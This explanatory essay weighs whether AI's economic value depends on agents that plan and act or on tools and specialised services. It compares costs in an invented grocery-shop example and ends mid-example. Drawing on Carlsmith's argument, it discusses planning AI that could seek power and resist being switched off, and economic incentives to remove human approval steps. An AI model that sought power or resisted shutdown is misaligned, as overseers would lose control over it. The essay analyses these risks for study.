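# How much economic value depends on AI that plans and acts

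## What it means for an AI to plan and act, and what its usefulness is compared with

An AI agent is a system that chooses a sequence of steps toward an objective and carries them out. Researchers and businesses disagree about how much of AI's economic value depends on such systems. Some argue that the most valuable work, such as running a company, managing operations or doing science, consists largely of making and carrying out plans, and that AI that can't do this will capture little of that work's value. Others expect most of the value to come from software that forecasts, designs or answers questions and leaves people to act. Still others expect most of it to come from agents and automated workflows that people supervise.

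The disagreement matters for the risks of AI as well as its profits. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a six-premise argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. One premise is that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy systems that plan. The argument needs this premise because systems that nobody has much reason to deploy could hardly take power, even if they were feasible to build. The systems he worries about also have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that the models they plan with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people, including what would happen if humans tried to switch them off.

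### What counts as planning

Carlsmith says a system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. His standard case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The person uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes to pick actions whose outcomes score well by some set of criteria. An AI system must do something close enough to this that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does the same. Carlsmith does not require a formal objective function, long-term goals, or planning in every circumstance.

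DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo meets the definition, and so does MuZero, a later program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. Carlsmith also counts various self-driving cars, as far as he understands how they work. A thermostat doesn't meet the definition, because it controls temperature without anything like planning with a model of the world. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, qualifies, because it executes long and flexible strategies but may not represent their long-term consequences.

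The written business plan is the most important case for the economic question. A text predictor such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, can continue a prompt announcing an excellent business plan by writing one. This is not planning in Carlsmith's sense, because the model does not produce the text in order to promote an objective. In a 2025 follow-up essay, Carlsmith separates the capability to plan from behaviour that planning drives. A language model may have the capability, but it does not choose its words by predicting their effects and comparing them with those of the alternatives. Carlsmith also grants in that essay that existing AI agents already satisfy the planning conditions "at least in weak forms". The two claims are compatible, even though the same language model may be at work in both cases, because an agent runs the model in a loop that lets it carry out a plan. As Anthropic's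 *Building effective agents* explains, an agent is typically just a language model that uses tools in a loop, with the result of each step feeding into the next.

Three things follow for anyone who wants to measure what planning is worth.

- A narrow system, meaning one that its makers built for a single kind of task, can still plan. AlphaGo does nothing but play Go. If self-driving taxis qualify, their fares are income from a narrow system and from a planning system at once.
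- A planner can consist of parts that do not plan. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's strategic work with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides a plan into sub-tasks. No single part pursues the company's earnings, but the assembly does.
- Planning does not entail strategic awareness. AlphaGo's model of the world stops at the edge of the board, so evidence that planning pays is not yet evidence that the kind of planner in Carlsmith's risk argument pays.

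Planning is also hard to identify from economic data. Carlsmith allows that a text predictor might do something like planning internally without its output showing it, and economic data cannot show what happens inside a model. At best, they record whether a person set the sequence of steps beforehand or the system chose them as it went along, which is a useful but imperfect sign of planning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes an older class of "reactive" agents that respond to each stimulus by rule, with no internal picture of their surroundings. Such a system acts without a person but does not plan.

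### One job done four ways

AI can restock a small grocery shop under several arrangements, and the word "agent" tends to obscure the differences between them.

A *tool* returns an answer, prediction or design and leaves the decision and the action to a person. For example, a forecasting program estimates next week's sales of every product and displays suggested quantities. The shopkeeper, who knows that the school next door is on holiday, cuts the sandwich order and phones the supplier. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who proposed that advanced AI could take this form. In his description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best by some measure. The tool then displays the result, as Google Maps displays a route that the driver can ignore, whereas the agent executes the action.

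A *fixed workflow* is a sequence of steps that people set in advance, some of which an AI model performs. For example, every night a script reads the stock counts, runs the forecast, fills in an order form for whatever is about to run short, has a language model write the covering email, and sends the order. If the dairy replies that it has no milk until Thursday, the script has no step for handling the reply, so the shelf stays empty until the shopkeeper notices.

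Now suppose the shopkeeper has a *supervised agent* and asks it to keep the shop stocked over a holiday weekend for less than $3,000. The agent reads the stock counts and runs the same forecast. It finds that the dairy has no milk, compares two other suppliers on price and delivery time, shifts some money from bread to ice because the weekend will be hot, and presents a list of orders. No order goes out until the shopkeeper approves it. An agent is supervised if a person checks its plan, steps or results before they take effect.

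An *unsupervised agent* does all of this and places the orders itself. Its results take effect without a person checking each one, so the shopkeeper finds out what it bought when the goods are delivered.

### Whether it plans, and whether anyone checks

The four arrangements differ in whether the system works out the steps and whether a person checks before it acts, so they don't fall on a single scale of independence. The nightly script runs unchecked but does no planning. The supervised agent plans a good deal but needs permission for even a small purchase. It may use the same model and tools as the unsupervised agent, and even make the same plan, in which case the two differ only in whether a person must approve the actions.

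Industry definitions mix the two questions. Lassiter and Bent find that the term "agent" still has no standard meaning. They quote OpenAI as defining agents as systems that accomplish tasks "independently" on a user's behalf, which is mostly about the absence of a person. They quote Anthropic as defining agents as systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. This definition distinguishes agents from workflows by who chooses the steps.

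Engineers have long used scales to grade how much a human is involved in operating an automated system. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea vehicles remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can choose this level independently of how capable the agent is. In their example, the model, the tools and the request (the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay the same, and only the user's role changes, from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer.

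Their scale also shows how the distinction between agents and tools can blur. When the user is an operator, the user does the long-range planning and the agent helps on request, so enough supervision turns an agent back into a tool. When the user is an approver, the agent stops for permission only in specified risky situations. A shopkeeper who approves only orders above $500 has a supervised agent for large orders and an unsupervised one for small orders. Many real deployments are probably similar mixtures.

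How much a check can achieve also depends on the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. The supplier may take back forty surplus tins of soup, but not forty surplus trays of fresh fish. The shopkeeper's approval makes a mistaken fish order less likely, but doesn't reduce what the mistake costs if it still happens.

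Whether an AI needs to plan and whether people need to check its actions are separate questions, so evidence about one may not answer the other. A bank that requires human approval for everything its AI does clearly values checking, but it may still need the AI to plan. Carlsmith argues that even a system that only informs people may do better if it plans what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. Similarly, strong sales of products called "agents" do not show that buyers want to stop checking them.

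### Useful compared with what

The economically relevant measure of an agent's work is its *added value*, which is the agent's worth minus the worth of the next best way of doing the same work, both net of costs. For example, an agent that restocks a shop does valuable work, since a shop with empty shelves earns nothing. But the agent shouldn't be credited with the shop's income, because the shelves would be restocked some other way without it.

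*Net value = worth of the work − running cost − cost of checking − expected loss from errors that get through*

*Added value = net value with the agent − net value with the best alternative*

Suppose that perfect restocking would bring the shop $1,000 of gross profit a week, and that the shopkeeper's time is worth $20 an hour. The weekly running cost includes the software and any work the shopkeeper still does.

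| Method | Running cost | Checking | Errors | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper alone | $100 | $0 | $120 | $780 |
| Tool | $25 | $20 | $80 | $875 |
| Fixed workflow | $20 | $0 | $90 | $890 |
| Supervised agent | $20 | $20 | $40 | $920 |
| Unsupervised agent | $20 | $0 | $75 | $905 |

The supervised agent adds $30 of value over the nightly script, the best method that does not plan. A vendor could truthfully advertise larger figures, such as the $1,000 of business the agent handles a week or the $140 it adds compared with the shopkeeper working alone. Removing the human check lowers the agent's value by $15, because the extra errors cost more than the hour saved is worth. Slightly different error rates would reverse either the gain from planning or the loss from removing the check.

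An agent's added value depends on the best alternative to it. If nobody had written the nightly script, that alternative would be the tool, and the agent would add $45. A better script would reduce the agent's added value, perhaps to nothing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people using agents, but it advises developers to look for the simplest solution that works and to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves outcomes. In the table, that means considering the fixed workflow and the tool before the options in the bottom two rows. Anthropic also warns that agents bring higher costs and errors that can compound, and it considers a single well-prepared call to a language model enough for many applications.

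The agent in the example runs the same sales forecast that the tool displays, so the forecast's value comes from neither planning nor acting, and an estimate that credits it to the agent will be too high. A firm can use a positive estimate to decide what to buy at today's prices, but the estimate does not establish that the work could never be done well another way. Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a broad sense. For example, if people will pay for tables and the cheapest way to make them uses flammable wood, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay as much or more for fire-resistant ones. Firms might likewise deploy planning systems because they are the cheapest available way to automate a task that does not require planning.

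### Three claims of different strength

People who say that the economy will "need" agents may mean any of three things.

The weak claim is that agents are useful, in that they do some work worth more than it costs. The middle claim is that agents are more useful than every alternative for some valuable tasks, so their added value there is positive. The strong claim is that most of the value of AI requires agents, meaning that more than half of it would be lost if they disappeared and every user switched to the next best method.

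In the invented shop, the weak claim is true, and the middle claim is true by a margin of $30 a week. The strong claim is false because AI improves on the unaided shopkeeper by at most $140 a week, and the fixed workflow alone accounts for $110 of that, so planning accounts for only about a fifth of the gain. Each claim also has a stricter version about unsupervised agents, which includes a supervised agent among the alternatives. Under the stricter version, even the middle claim is false in the shop.

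Carlsmith's risk argument requires something like the middle claim to hold for strategically aware planners and for tasks valuable enough to create strong incentives. It does not require the strong claim. Carlsmith expects any such planners to work alongside a wide variety of other systems, and thinks they may not be a very important part of the picture. He writes that he would be substantially comforted to learn that they were not uniquely useful. His 2025 essay adds that people can probably get a large amount of useful cognitive work out of AI systems that are not agents of the dangerous kind, which is in tension with the strong claim but consistent with the middle one.

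The claims also need different evidence. A report that an agent finished a software project supports only the weak claim. The middle claim requires comparing the agent with a tool, a fixed workflow or a person doing the same work, including the costs of checking and errors. The strong claim requires adding up such comparisons across the economy, including for tasks where nobody has yet tried to build the alternative.

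## The case that the most valuable work needs AI that plans and acts

A company launching a new product has to choose a price, supplier and launch date before it knows how customers will respond, and it can't launch the same product a thousand times to find out which choices work. Carlsmith argues that much of the work people want AI to do is like this. His examples are creating and selling profitable products, designing and running scientific experiments, and achieving political and military goals. Doing these well seems to require choosing actions by their predicted outcomes, and AI that can't plan this way would, at least at first glance, be severely limited.

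Planning matters most where there is little room for trial and error. If people already know the right response to a situation, they can write it down as a rule. If the situation recurs often enough, a system can learn from past cases, as a fraud detector does from millions of card payments. Neither method helps much when a firm's only supplier goes bankrupt for the first time. Someone has to work out the likely result of each of several responses and choose one.

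Dividing the work into smaller jobs doesn't obviously remove the need to plan, partly because modules that don't plan individually can still plan together. Carlsmith also sees planning in many of the smaller jobs, such as gathering information efficiently, dealing with stakeholders and allocating resources. He thinks strategic awareness is useful for similar reasons. For example, a system that negotiates with suppliers has to understand what the other people involved want and how it could reach its objective.

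*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which holds that writing special-purpose software for every profitable task would be infeasible, and that some of the tasks would change before programmers had finished. Software that can learn, reason and plan across many domains would avoid this problem. Carlsmith adds that most useful tasks may lack large training datasets, so it might be most efficient to train a general planner and then adapt it, even to tasks that don't need planning.

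Carlsmith nevertheless puts most weight on the usefulness of planning and strategic awareness, so evidence against it would reassure him. He gives an 80% probability that, if strategically aware planners become feasible by 2070, there will be strong incentives to build them. The remaining 20% comes mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness aren't that useful, even for tasks that seem to need them.

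By 2025 AI companies were openly trying to build AI that plans and acts. Carlsmith notes in his essay of that year that developers want AI that can follow instructions such as "run this company" or complete a week-long coding project, and that a good artificial employee would have to plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), says that labs are making AI agentic because it makes business sense, and that longer tasks demand more initiative. These ambitions are evidence of what companies expect to sell, which is weaker than evidence of what the systems are worth. Carlsmith sees no strong argument, however, that AI with unbounded time horizons would be commercially useful, since many tasks are short and even "help this company grow" might cover only five years.

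All of this supports the view that valuable work needs planning, but a person could do the planning with tools such as sales forecasts, whether they run a shop or a large company. The case for AI that plans and acts therefore also depends on the claim that a person working with tools will do the job worse, more slowly or at greater cost than the AI would.

### Results instead of advice

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that buyers want results, and that advice is only a means to them. People who ask for directions want to be at their destination, and people who pay for stock tips want money, but somebody still has to act on the advice. Branwen therefore expects buyers to systematically prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. He accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, but thinks the pressure towards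 agents will persist.

The strength of this pressure depends on how much work lies between the advice and the result. A stock tip that stays good for only a few microseconds is worthless to a human trader, who can't act on it in time. But executives who act on advice about where to build a factory add perhaps a few weeks to a project that takes years. A driver who follows a map also reaches the destination, so the value a self-driving car adds is only the driver's time and attention it saves, plus any difference in safety or cost.

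People can also want results without wanting a system that plans. For example, a nightly restocking script can keep a grocery shop's shelves full without planning anything.

One of Branwen's examples comes closer to isolating the value of looking ahead, because the system's job stayed the same while the method changed. YouTube used to choose recommendations by predicting which video a user would watch next. It later adopted REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method, to account for how a recommendation affects what the user does afterwards. In a 2019 talk, the project's lead researcher called the change "The largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". However, this is the lead's own assessment of the project, and it includes no figure for the gain. It is also unclear whether the new system planned in Carlsmith's sense, because reinforcement learning can train a system to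 make choices that lead to better results without using a model of the world.

Another part of the economic argument is that human involvement may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked among moves that the programs suggested, and by around 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Chess is a favourable case for automation, because the rules never change and a program can easily practise for millions of games, but it does show that a person's involvement can have negative value once the machine is good enough.

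### How much a human step slows the work down

Even a person who makes no mistakes takes time. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the limit that this puts on automation. Suppose human steps take a share *h* of the time a job originally needs, and AI does everything else *s* times faster. The job then takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* of its original time, so:

*Speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)*

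As *s* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/*h*.

| Human share of original time | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 20% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 5% | 6.9× | 16.8× | 20× |

Branwen applies the law to high-frequency trading, in which firms profit by reacting to prices faster than their rivals. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, improving the software can at most double the firm's speed, which he calls a crippling disadvantage.

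The law also explains why pressure to remove people can grow as AI improves. If human steps take 5% of the time a job requires, removing them before AI speeds up the rest would make the job only about 5% faster. Once AI does the rest 100 times faster, those same steps account for 84% of the time the job takes. Carlsmith makes the same point less formally when he suggests that slower humans may become an increasing drag on what a system can do.

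Speed is worth paying for when somebody loses money by waiting. In trading, the fastest firm takes the profit. In computer security, an intruder may copy more files every minute. Delays also add up in work with many steps that must happen in order. For example, if each of a hundred experiments depends on the result of the last, and a person needs an hour to approve each one, the approvals alone will take a hundred hours.

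The gain is often small. If a supplier takes two days to deliver, removing the shopkeeper's five-minute approval saves less than 0.2% of the time it takes to restock the shop, because delivery takes up nearly all of it. Amdahl's law also limits how quickly a firm can finish one job, rather than how many jobs it can finish in a week. An insurer with a thousand independent claims can hire more reviewers and process the claims in parallel, so needing reviewers adds to its costs but doesn't limit its output.

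Faster work may also contain more errors. Suppose an intrusion costs a firm $10,000 an hour and a person takes half an hour to approve each response. Letting the AI respond immediately saves $5,000 per intrusion. If this also raises the chance of a mistaken $20,000 shutdown by ten percentage points, the expected extra loss is $2,000, so the firm should drop the approval step. If the intrusion costs only $1,000 an hour, the saving falls to $500 and the firm should keep the approval step.

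The formula takes the human share as given, but new software can change how long people spend on a job. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with agentic assistants, even though they believed they were faster.

Amdahl's law is a reason to remove human steps, but removing them doesn't require AI that plans. For example, a trading program can follow fixed rules in microseconds with nobody checking. The economic case for AI that plans therefore depends on work that is both urgent and too unpredictable for fixed rules, or on work where using such AI costs less than paying a person.

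### Choosing what to look at

Branwen's second argument, which he considers more important, is that even a system whose only job is to answer questions will answer them better if it can act, because it can then choose what to compute, read and test.

A simple search shows how large the gain can be. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, above which a material always fails and below which it never does. Finding it to within about a degree takes on the order of a thousand samples if the engineer tests at random temperatures, but only about ten if the engineer starts at 500 degrees and then always tests the middle of the remaining range. In general, the number of samples needed to reduce the error to ε grows like 1/ε with random testing but only like log(1/ε) with well-chosen tests. Branwen cites this result for a toy problem, and mentions that clinical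 trials which analyse their data as it comes in can often stop after a fraction of the usual number of patients.

He finds the same advantage at many levels of machine learning. Neural networks do better when they can focus on the relevant parts of an input and run longer on hard problems. Training goes better when the model can select the examples on which its predictions are least certain. AlphaGo first learned by predicting the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the records. The problem is harder for a robot arm, because a data set of random movements might not contain a single successful grip.

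These examples make a persuasive case that choosing is valuable, but many of the choices aren't agentic planning. The engineer's halving rule fits in a few lines of code. A network's attention mechanism, which weights the parts of an input, works just as well in a program that only answers questions. Other choices happen during training, and the developer can then sell the trained system as a tool. AlphaGo would play just as well if it only suggested moves and a human placed the stones.

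The argument is most relevant to planning when a system has to act during the job and no simple rule identifies what to try next. Software repair is a good example, since running a program often reveals what reading it did not. *AgentForge* (2026) describes a system that runs every proposed code change, examines the failures and tries again. It solved 40% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems taken from real software projects. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the loop of testing and debugging contributed most. The system used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards, so the score is weak evidence about current agents. The comparison of components still supports Branwen's view that acting improves answers. However, AgentForge's designers had divided the work among five specialised agents in advance, and a fixed workflow can run tests too.

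### Whether an agent can always do what a tool does

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can do, and it can also act, so it will do better where acting helps and can match the tool elsewhere by only giving answers.

The proof is sound as a claim about the best that each kind of system could do. The highest point in a country can't be lower than the highest point in one of its provinces. But a buyer gets a particular agent, which may not perform as well as it could, and pays the costs that come with it. Branwen acknowledges part of this, noting that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

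If mistakes are expensive, an agent must be very reliable at holding back when it shouldn't act. Suppose a firm receives 100 customer requests, and a tool drafts a reply to each. An agent can also change the customer's order. For ten of the requests, this adds $10 each, for a total gain of $100. For the other 90, changing the order is a mistake that costs $100 each time. One mistake cancels that gain, so the agent has to leave the order alone in at least 89 of the 90 cases just to match the tool. The firm could pay someone to check each request, but at $1 per check, this would also use up the $100.

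A tool's inability to act also has some value. A forecasting program with no access to the ordering system can't order the wrong fish, and the shopkeeper knows this without checking. The shopkeeper can be less sure about an agent that is able to place orders but has learned not to.

Agents also usually cost more to build and run. Branwen concedes they can be harder to implement and need much more computing power to train, though he expects their advantage to grow as hardware improves and tasks become more valuable. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) finds that agents often process substantially more text than models that answer in a single pass, while performing only moderately well. According to *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, a coding agent often makes dozens of model calls for one task, and each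 call has to wait for the previous one.

Higher running costs may matter little if the work is valuable. The full *AgentForge* pipeline cost about 2.7 times as much as a single-agent baseline, but it processed all 300 problems for about $43, or roughly 14 cents per attempt and 36 cents per problem solved. That is tiny next to a programmer's wages. Incorrect or insecure code, a risk *AgentForge* also mentions, is probably the greater expense. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out that ranking coding agents by accuracy doesn't by itself establish whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra cost. The superset proof doesn't establish whether the gains from agents justify their cost either.

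### The poor record of claims that a task needs planning

The main objection to this case comes from Carlsmith himself. People often infer that an AI will need a certain capability to do a task because humans use that capability to do it. His impression is that such claims have a "quite poor" track record. Human minds evolved under different constraints from those that shape AI systems, so the two may do the same work in different ways. For example, an observer who reasoned only from the usefulness of planning might wrongly conclude that squirrels are planning for the winter when they bury nuts.

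His examples in 2021 included driving and writing complex code. The self-driving cars of the time had little broad understanding of what was going on, though driving seems to require it. Systems like GPT-3 could produce code by predicting text, and it was unclear whether they planned in any real sense, even though one might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning.

In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one participant observed that AI systems had become much more general than advocates of tool AI had predicted, yet remained "extremely non-agentic". This surprised the participant, who had expected such general capability to require agency. Another still thought development was heading towards agents, and promised to admit having been very wrong if the leading systems were still basically autocomplete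 five years later.

Coding has since moved towards agents. *ACEM* (2026) contrasts assistants that suggest or complete single actions with agents that interpret what a developer wants, break the task down and plan it. It notes that the best agents now resolve a substantial and growing fraction of the real software issues in benchmarks. This is compatible with Carlsmith's example, because the task has changed. GPT-3 completed short pieces of code, while current agents find a bug in a large project, edit several files and run tests to check the repair. Planning may help with such repairs even if a system can write a function without it.

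Even for repairs, the spread of agents doesn't prove that planning is necessary. Agentless, a system that locates a fault and then repairs it in a fixed sequence, can remain competitive with agents that choose their own steps, according to *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* also describes simpler, non-agentic pipelines as competitive on the same tasks. Both papers say this while reviewing earlier work, so neither provides new evidence about the newest models. *TDFlow* (2025) presents a later system that deliberately prevents the language model from choosing the steps of the overall workflow, although the workflow's components are small agents with tools.

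*Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that fixed workflows struggle to adapt when a problem requires several rounds of incremental changes, whereas agents can plan, act and reconsider. This fits Carlsmith's argument, since the right second step depends on what happened after the first, so the designer can't specify it in advance. But the paper also finds that training a model on the steps of a fixed workflow makes its later training as an agent more stable and efficient. Much of what makes an agent useful may therefore be skill at finding and fixing bugs, which a workflow could also use.

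The record on coding therefore weakens the claim that valuable tasks require planning, though planning may still add value on longer, less predictable ones. Running a company is even less predictable, so it may need more planning than software repair. It is also harder to learn from, because an executive who enters a new market may wait years to learn whether the decision was right, while a programmer can often test a repair within minutes.

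## The case that tools and specialised services capture most of the value

A company deciding whether to enter a new market can get a demand forecast, a list of options and a draft budget from software and still leave the decision to its board. People who expect tools and narrow systems to capture most of AI's value think most valuable work can be done this way. They accept that somebody has to plan, but they expect either that a person with good software will do it or that specialised systems will leave little planning to do.

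Most people who developed this view did so because they worried about the dangers of AI agents. They put more effort into showing that tools could be very useful than into estimating how much value tools would miss.

### Displaying the best action without taking it

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, criticised a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI, partly for assuming that such AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. He thought nearly all software worked like this or easily could. For example, Watson, the program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each.

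The argument is that if programmers can separate calculating the best action from executing it, they can leave out the execution without making the calculation any worse. Karnofsky suspected, though without much confidence, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring actions before taking any. If so, even a very advanced AI could run as a tool.

Karnofsky also answered the objection, which Branwen later developed, that a system gives better answers if it can choose what to look at. A tool can recommend what data to collect and explain why. For example, an engineer looking for the temperature at which a material fails can let software choose each of ten tests and run each one by hand, which gives nearly all the benefit of choosing well. Karnofsky added that once the system's proposals had proved sound, people could let it gather some kinds of data without review, although this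 makes it somewhat more like an agent.

A tool that doesn't carry out actions is almost as useful as one that does when one calculation leads to one decision, but less so when each calculation depends on the result of the last action. If a software repair takes 30 rounds of testing, and a programmer spends two minutes per round running the test and pasting the result back into the tool, the programmer loses an hour. Current coding agents save that hour, but so does a fixed workflow that runs the tests automatically.

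Because the two steps are separable, adding execution to a tool is also easy. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described doing this as a normal part of the job: write a program that answers a question, and once its answers are reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. If most buyers behave like this, tools that only give answers will last only until people trust them. But the administrator was automating processes they already understood, which a script can often do. The comment is therefore better evidence that people want to stop approving routine actions than that they want software to plan.

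### Many services instead of one general agent

Karnofsky was concerned with how a single system should behave, but Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, asked whether anyone would need one. He proposed a model called comprehensive AI services, in which developers keep adding systems that each perform some task, such as translating a document, driving a car or designing a spacecraft. One of these services would be developing new services. Customers could eventually get almost any work done, even if no single system could do all of it, and agents would be one of many types of product.

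In Chapter 12 of his report, Drexler argues that general agents "offer no compelling value". He starts from the fact that customers pay for services, which they judge by scope, quality, reliability and the money, time and effort required. No single service needs every ability. A car, for example, doesn't need to prove theorems. The economy as a whole does need a way to add abilities as new demands arise, but developers can provide this by automating their own work of specifying, designing, testing and deploying services, and improving them in use.

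A general agent that improved itself would have to do the same development work internally. Drexler sees little benefit and several disadvantages in combining all of that work in one system. When services are separate, developers can test each component, reuse the ones that work, compare rival proposals and use one system to check another's output for faults. A hospital could replace a faulty diagnostic service without changing the one that schedules its operating theatres.

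The chapter gives only limited support to the view that tools capture most of the value. Drexler claims that general agents that modify themselves, and are apt to pursue goals in the wider world, would add little to a market that already contains AI services. He explicitly counts stable, bounded agents as services, and in the next chapter he calls general agent services "surely useful". A coding agent that plans a repair, edits the files and runs the tests would fit his model. His claim could be true even if bounded agents earned most of the market's income, so it doesn't imply that planning has little economic value.

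Part of the claim is also true by definition. Drexler uses "comprehensive" to mean as general as a general agent, so a complete set of services can do whatever the agent can. It remains uncertain how much the set would cost to build and how long it would take. Drexler notes that critics expect high development costs. He answers that developers already build broad systems by combining narrower ones, so they don't need to start with a universal mind and divide it up. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, would combine components for vision, planning and speech.

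Language models weakened this answer. Drexler had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but by 2023 a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. That year he accepted that broad ability in one system was easier to build than he had argued, and that general agents might be more directly within reach. He still thought his account described the world well, because developers and users were adapting general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts. He knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent was worth more than an equally capable set of task-focused ones, though he expected developers to build general agents anyway.

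### A large predictor and a small agent

*GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, describes GPT as a generic problem-solver whose intelligence any agent can use, much as a driver uses a forklift's strength. That agent may be a person or an AI that developers have made from the same model by further training or prompting.

Barak expects this division because of how models are trained. A model can learn from existing text in trillions of small steps, whereas a system that learns by acting has to wait for the result of each action. He therefore expects most of an AI's intelligence to come from learning to predict static data, with a thin specialised layer added where someone needs an agent. For a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, he gave an illustrative figure of 99.9% for the predictor's share of the computing. That figure dates from before developers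 began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

Even if the figure were exact, it would measure the share of computing, which can differ from the share of value. A steering wheel costs much less than an engine, but few people would buy a car without a steering wheel. Barak accepts that agents will be useful and that people need not always be involved, and he doesn't claim that tools alone could match the economic benefits of agents.

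His argument matters more for comparing an agent with its alternatives. If the same model powers both the agent and the tool, a firm that uses the tool instead still gets most of the intelligence, and the agent's added value comes only from the thin layer. But a thin layer also costs little to add, so firms might deploy agents very widely even if each one adds only a little value.

Some researchers want developers to leave this layer off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposed a "Scientist AI" with two main parts. One would generate theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero that year to develop the idea.

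Scientist AI is a safety proposal, so it does not estimate how much income such a system would forgo. One intended use is to judge whether an agent's proposed action is too dangerous to allow, which assumes that other people are running agents. Another is to help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments. A laboratory using it this way would still need people, or some other system, to run the experiments and decide what to do when one failed.

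The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre also want companies to build powerful tools that people can control. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre objects to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but would allow systems that lack at least one of the three. That would allow more than just software that leaves every action to a person. A self-driving taxi could qualify because it does only one job, even though it acts by itself and arguably plans. An economy that followed Aguirre's advice would therefore keep some of the value of planning, so its success would not show that planning was unnecessary.

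### Why an automated economy might use few planners

Carlsmith thinks planning is very useful, but he also lists reasons why a highly automated economy might contain few systems that plan. He credits much of the list to an unpublished document by the researcher Ben Garfinkel.

Specialisation is the reason that bears most directly on economic value. A system with a narrower job has to deal with fewer situations, so designers can fix more of its responses in advance or train them from examples. Carlsmith points out that translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond don't seem to need planning, at least at current levels of performance. Perhaps most work in science, engineering and strategy won't need it either, once developers have divided that work finely enough.

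How much value this leaves for planners depends on the cost of the exceptions. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 invoices a month. Narrow systems can read, match to orders and pay 9,500 of them. The other 500 have problems, such as when a supplier has merged with another company and changed its bank details, and somebody has to work out what to do.

| | Routine invoices | Exceptions | Exceptions' share of cost |
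|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions cost $20 each | 9,500 × $3 = $28,500 | 500 × $20 = $10,000 | 26% |
| Exceptions cost $100 each | 9,500 × $3 = $28,500 | 500 × $100 = $50,000 | 64% |

These are the costs of having clerks do all the work, so automation can save at most this much. In both rows the narrow systems handle 95% of the invoices. In the first they can also save most of the money, but in the second most of the possible saving is in the exceptions. Counting the tasks that need no planning can therefore greatly overstate the share of value that narrow systems will capture.

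Other items on Carlsmith's list concern what people will choose to build, which may differ from what would be most productive. Developers may avoid systems that plan because the systems are dangerous or might deserve moral concern. These worries could keep such systems out of the economy without making them less useful, and Carlsmith doubts that everyone would give the worries equal weight. He also observed in 2021 that existing AI systems mostly lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, which might indicate what the economy would need. He recognised that this might only reflect what developers could build, and the spread of agents since then has weakened the evidence.

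Specialised tools may not remain free of planning as they improve. Carlsmith suggests that intense training on a task such as predicting text could produce a system that plans internally, even if its designers did not intend or notice this. A firm could then buy what it thought was a tool and get some of the benefits and risks of a planner.

### When no part plans but the whole does

The main reply to the case for specialised services is that a set of them can plan together. Carlsmith gives the example of a chief executive's work split among separate services that generate plans, predict earnings, predict whether human judges would approve, and split up tasks.

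Suppose the company depends on one unreliable supplier, and the first three systems produce these results:

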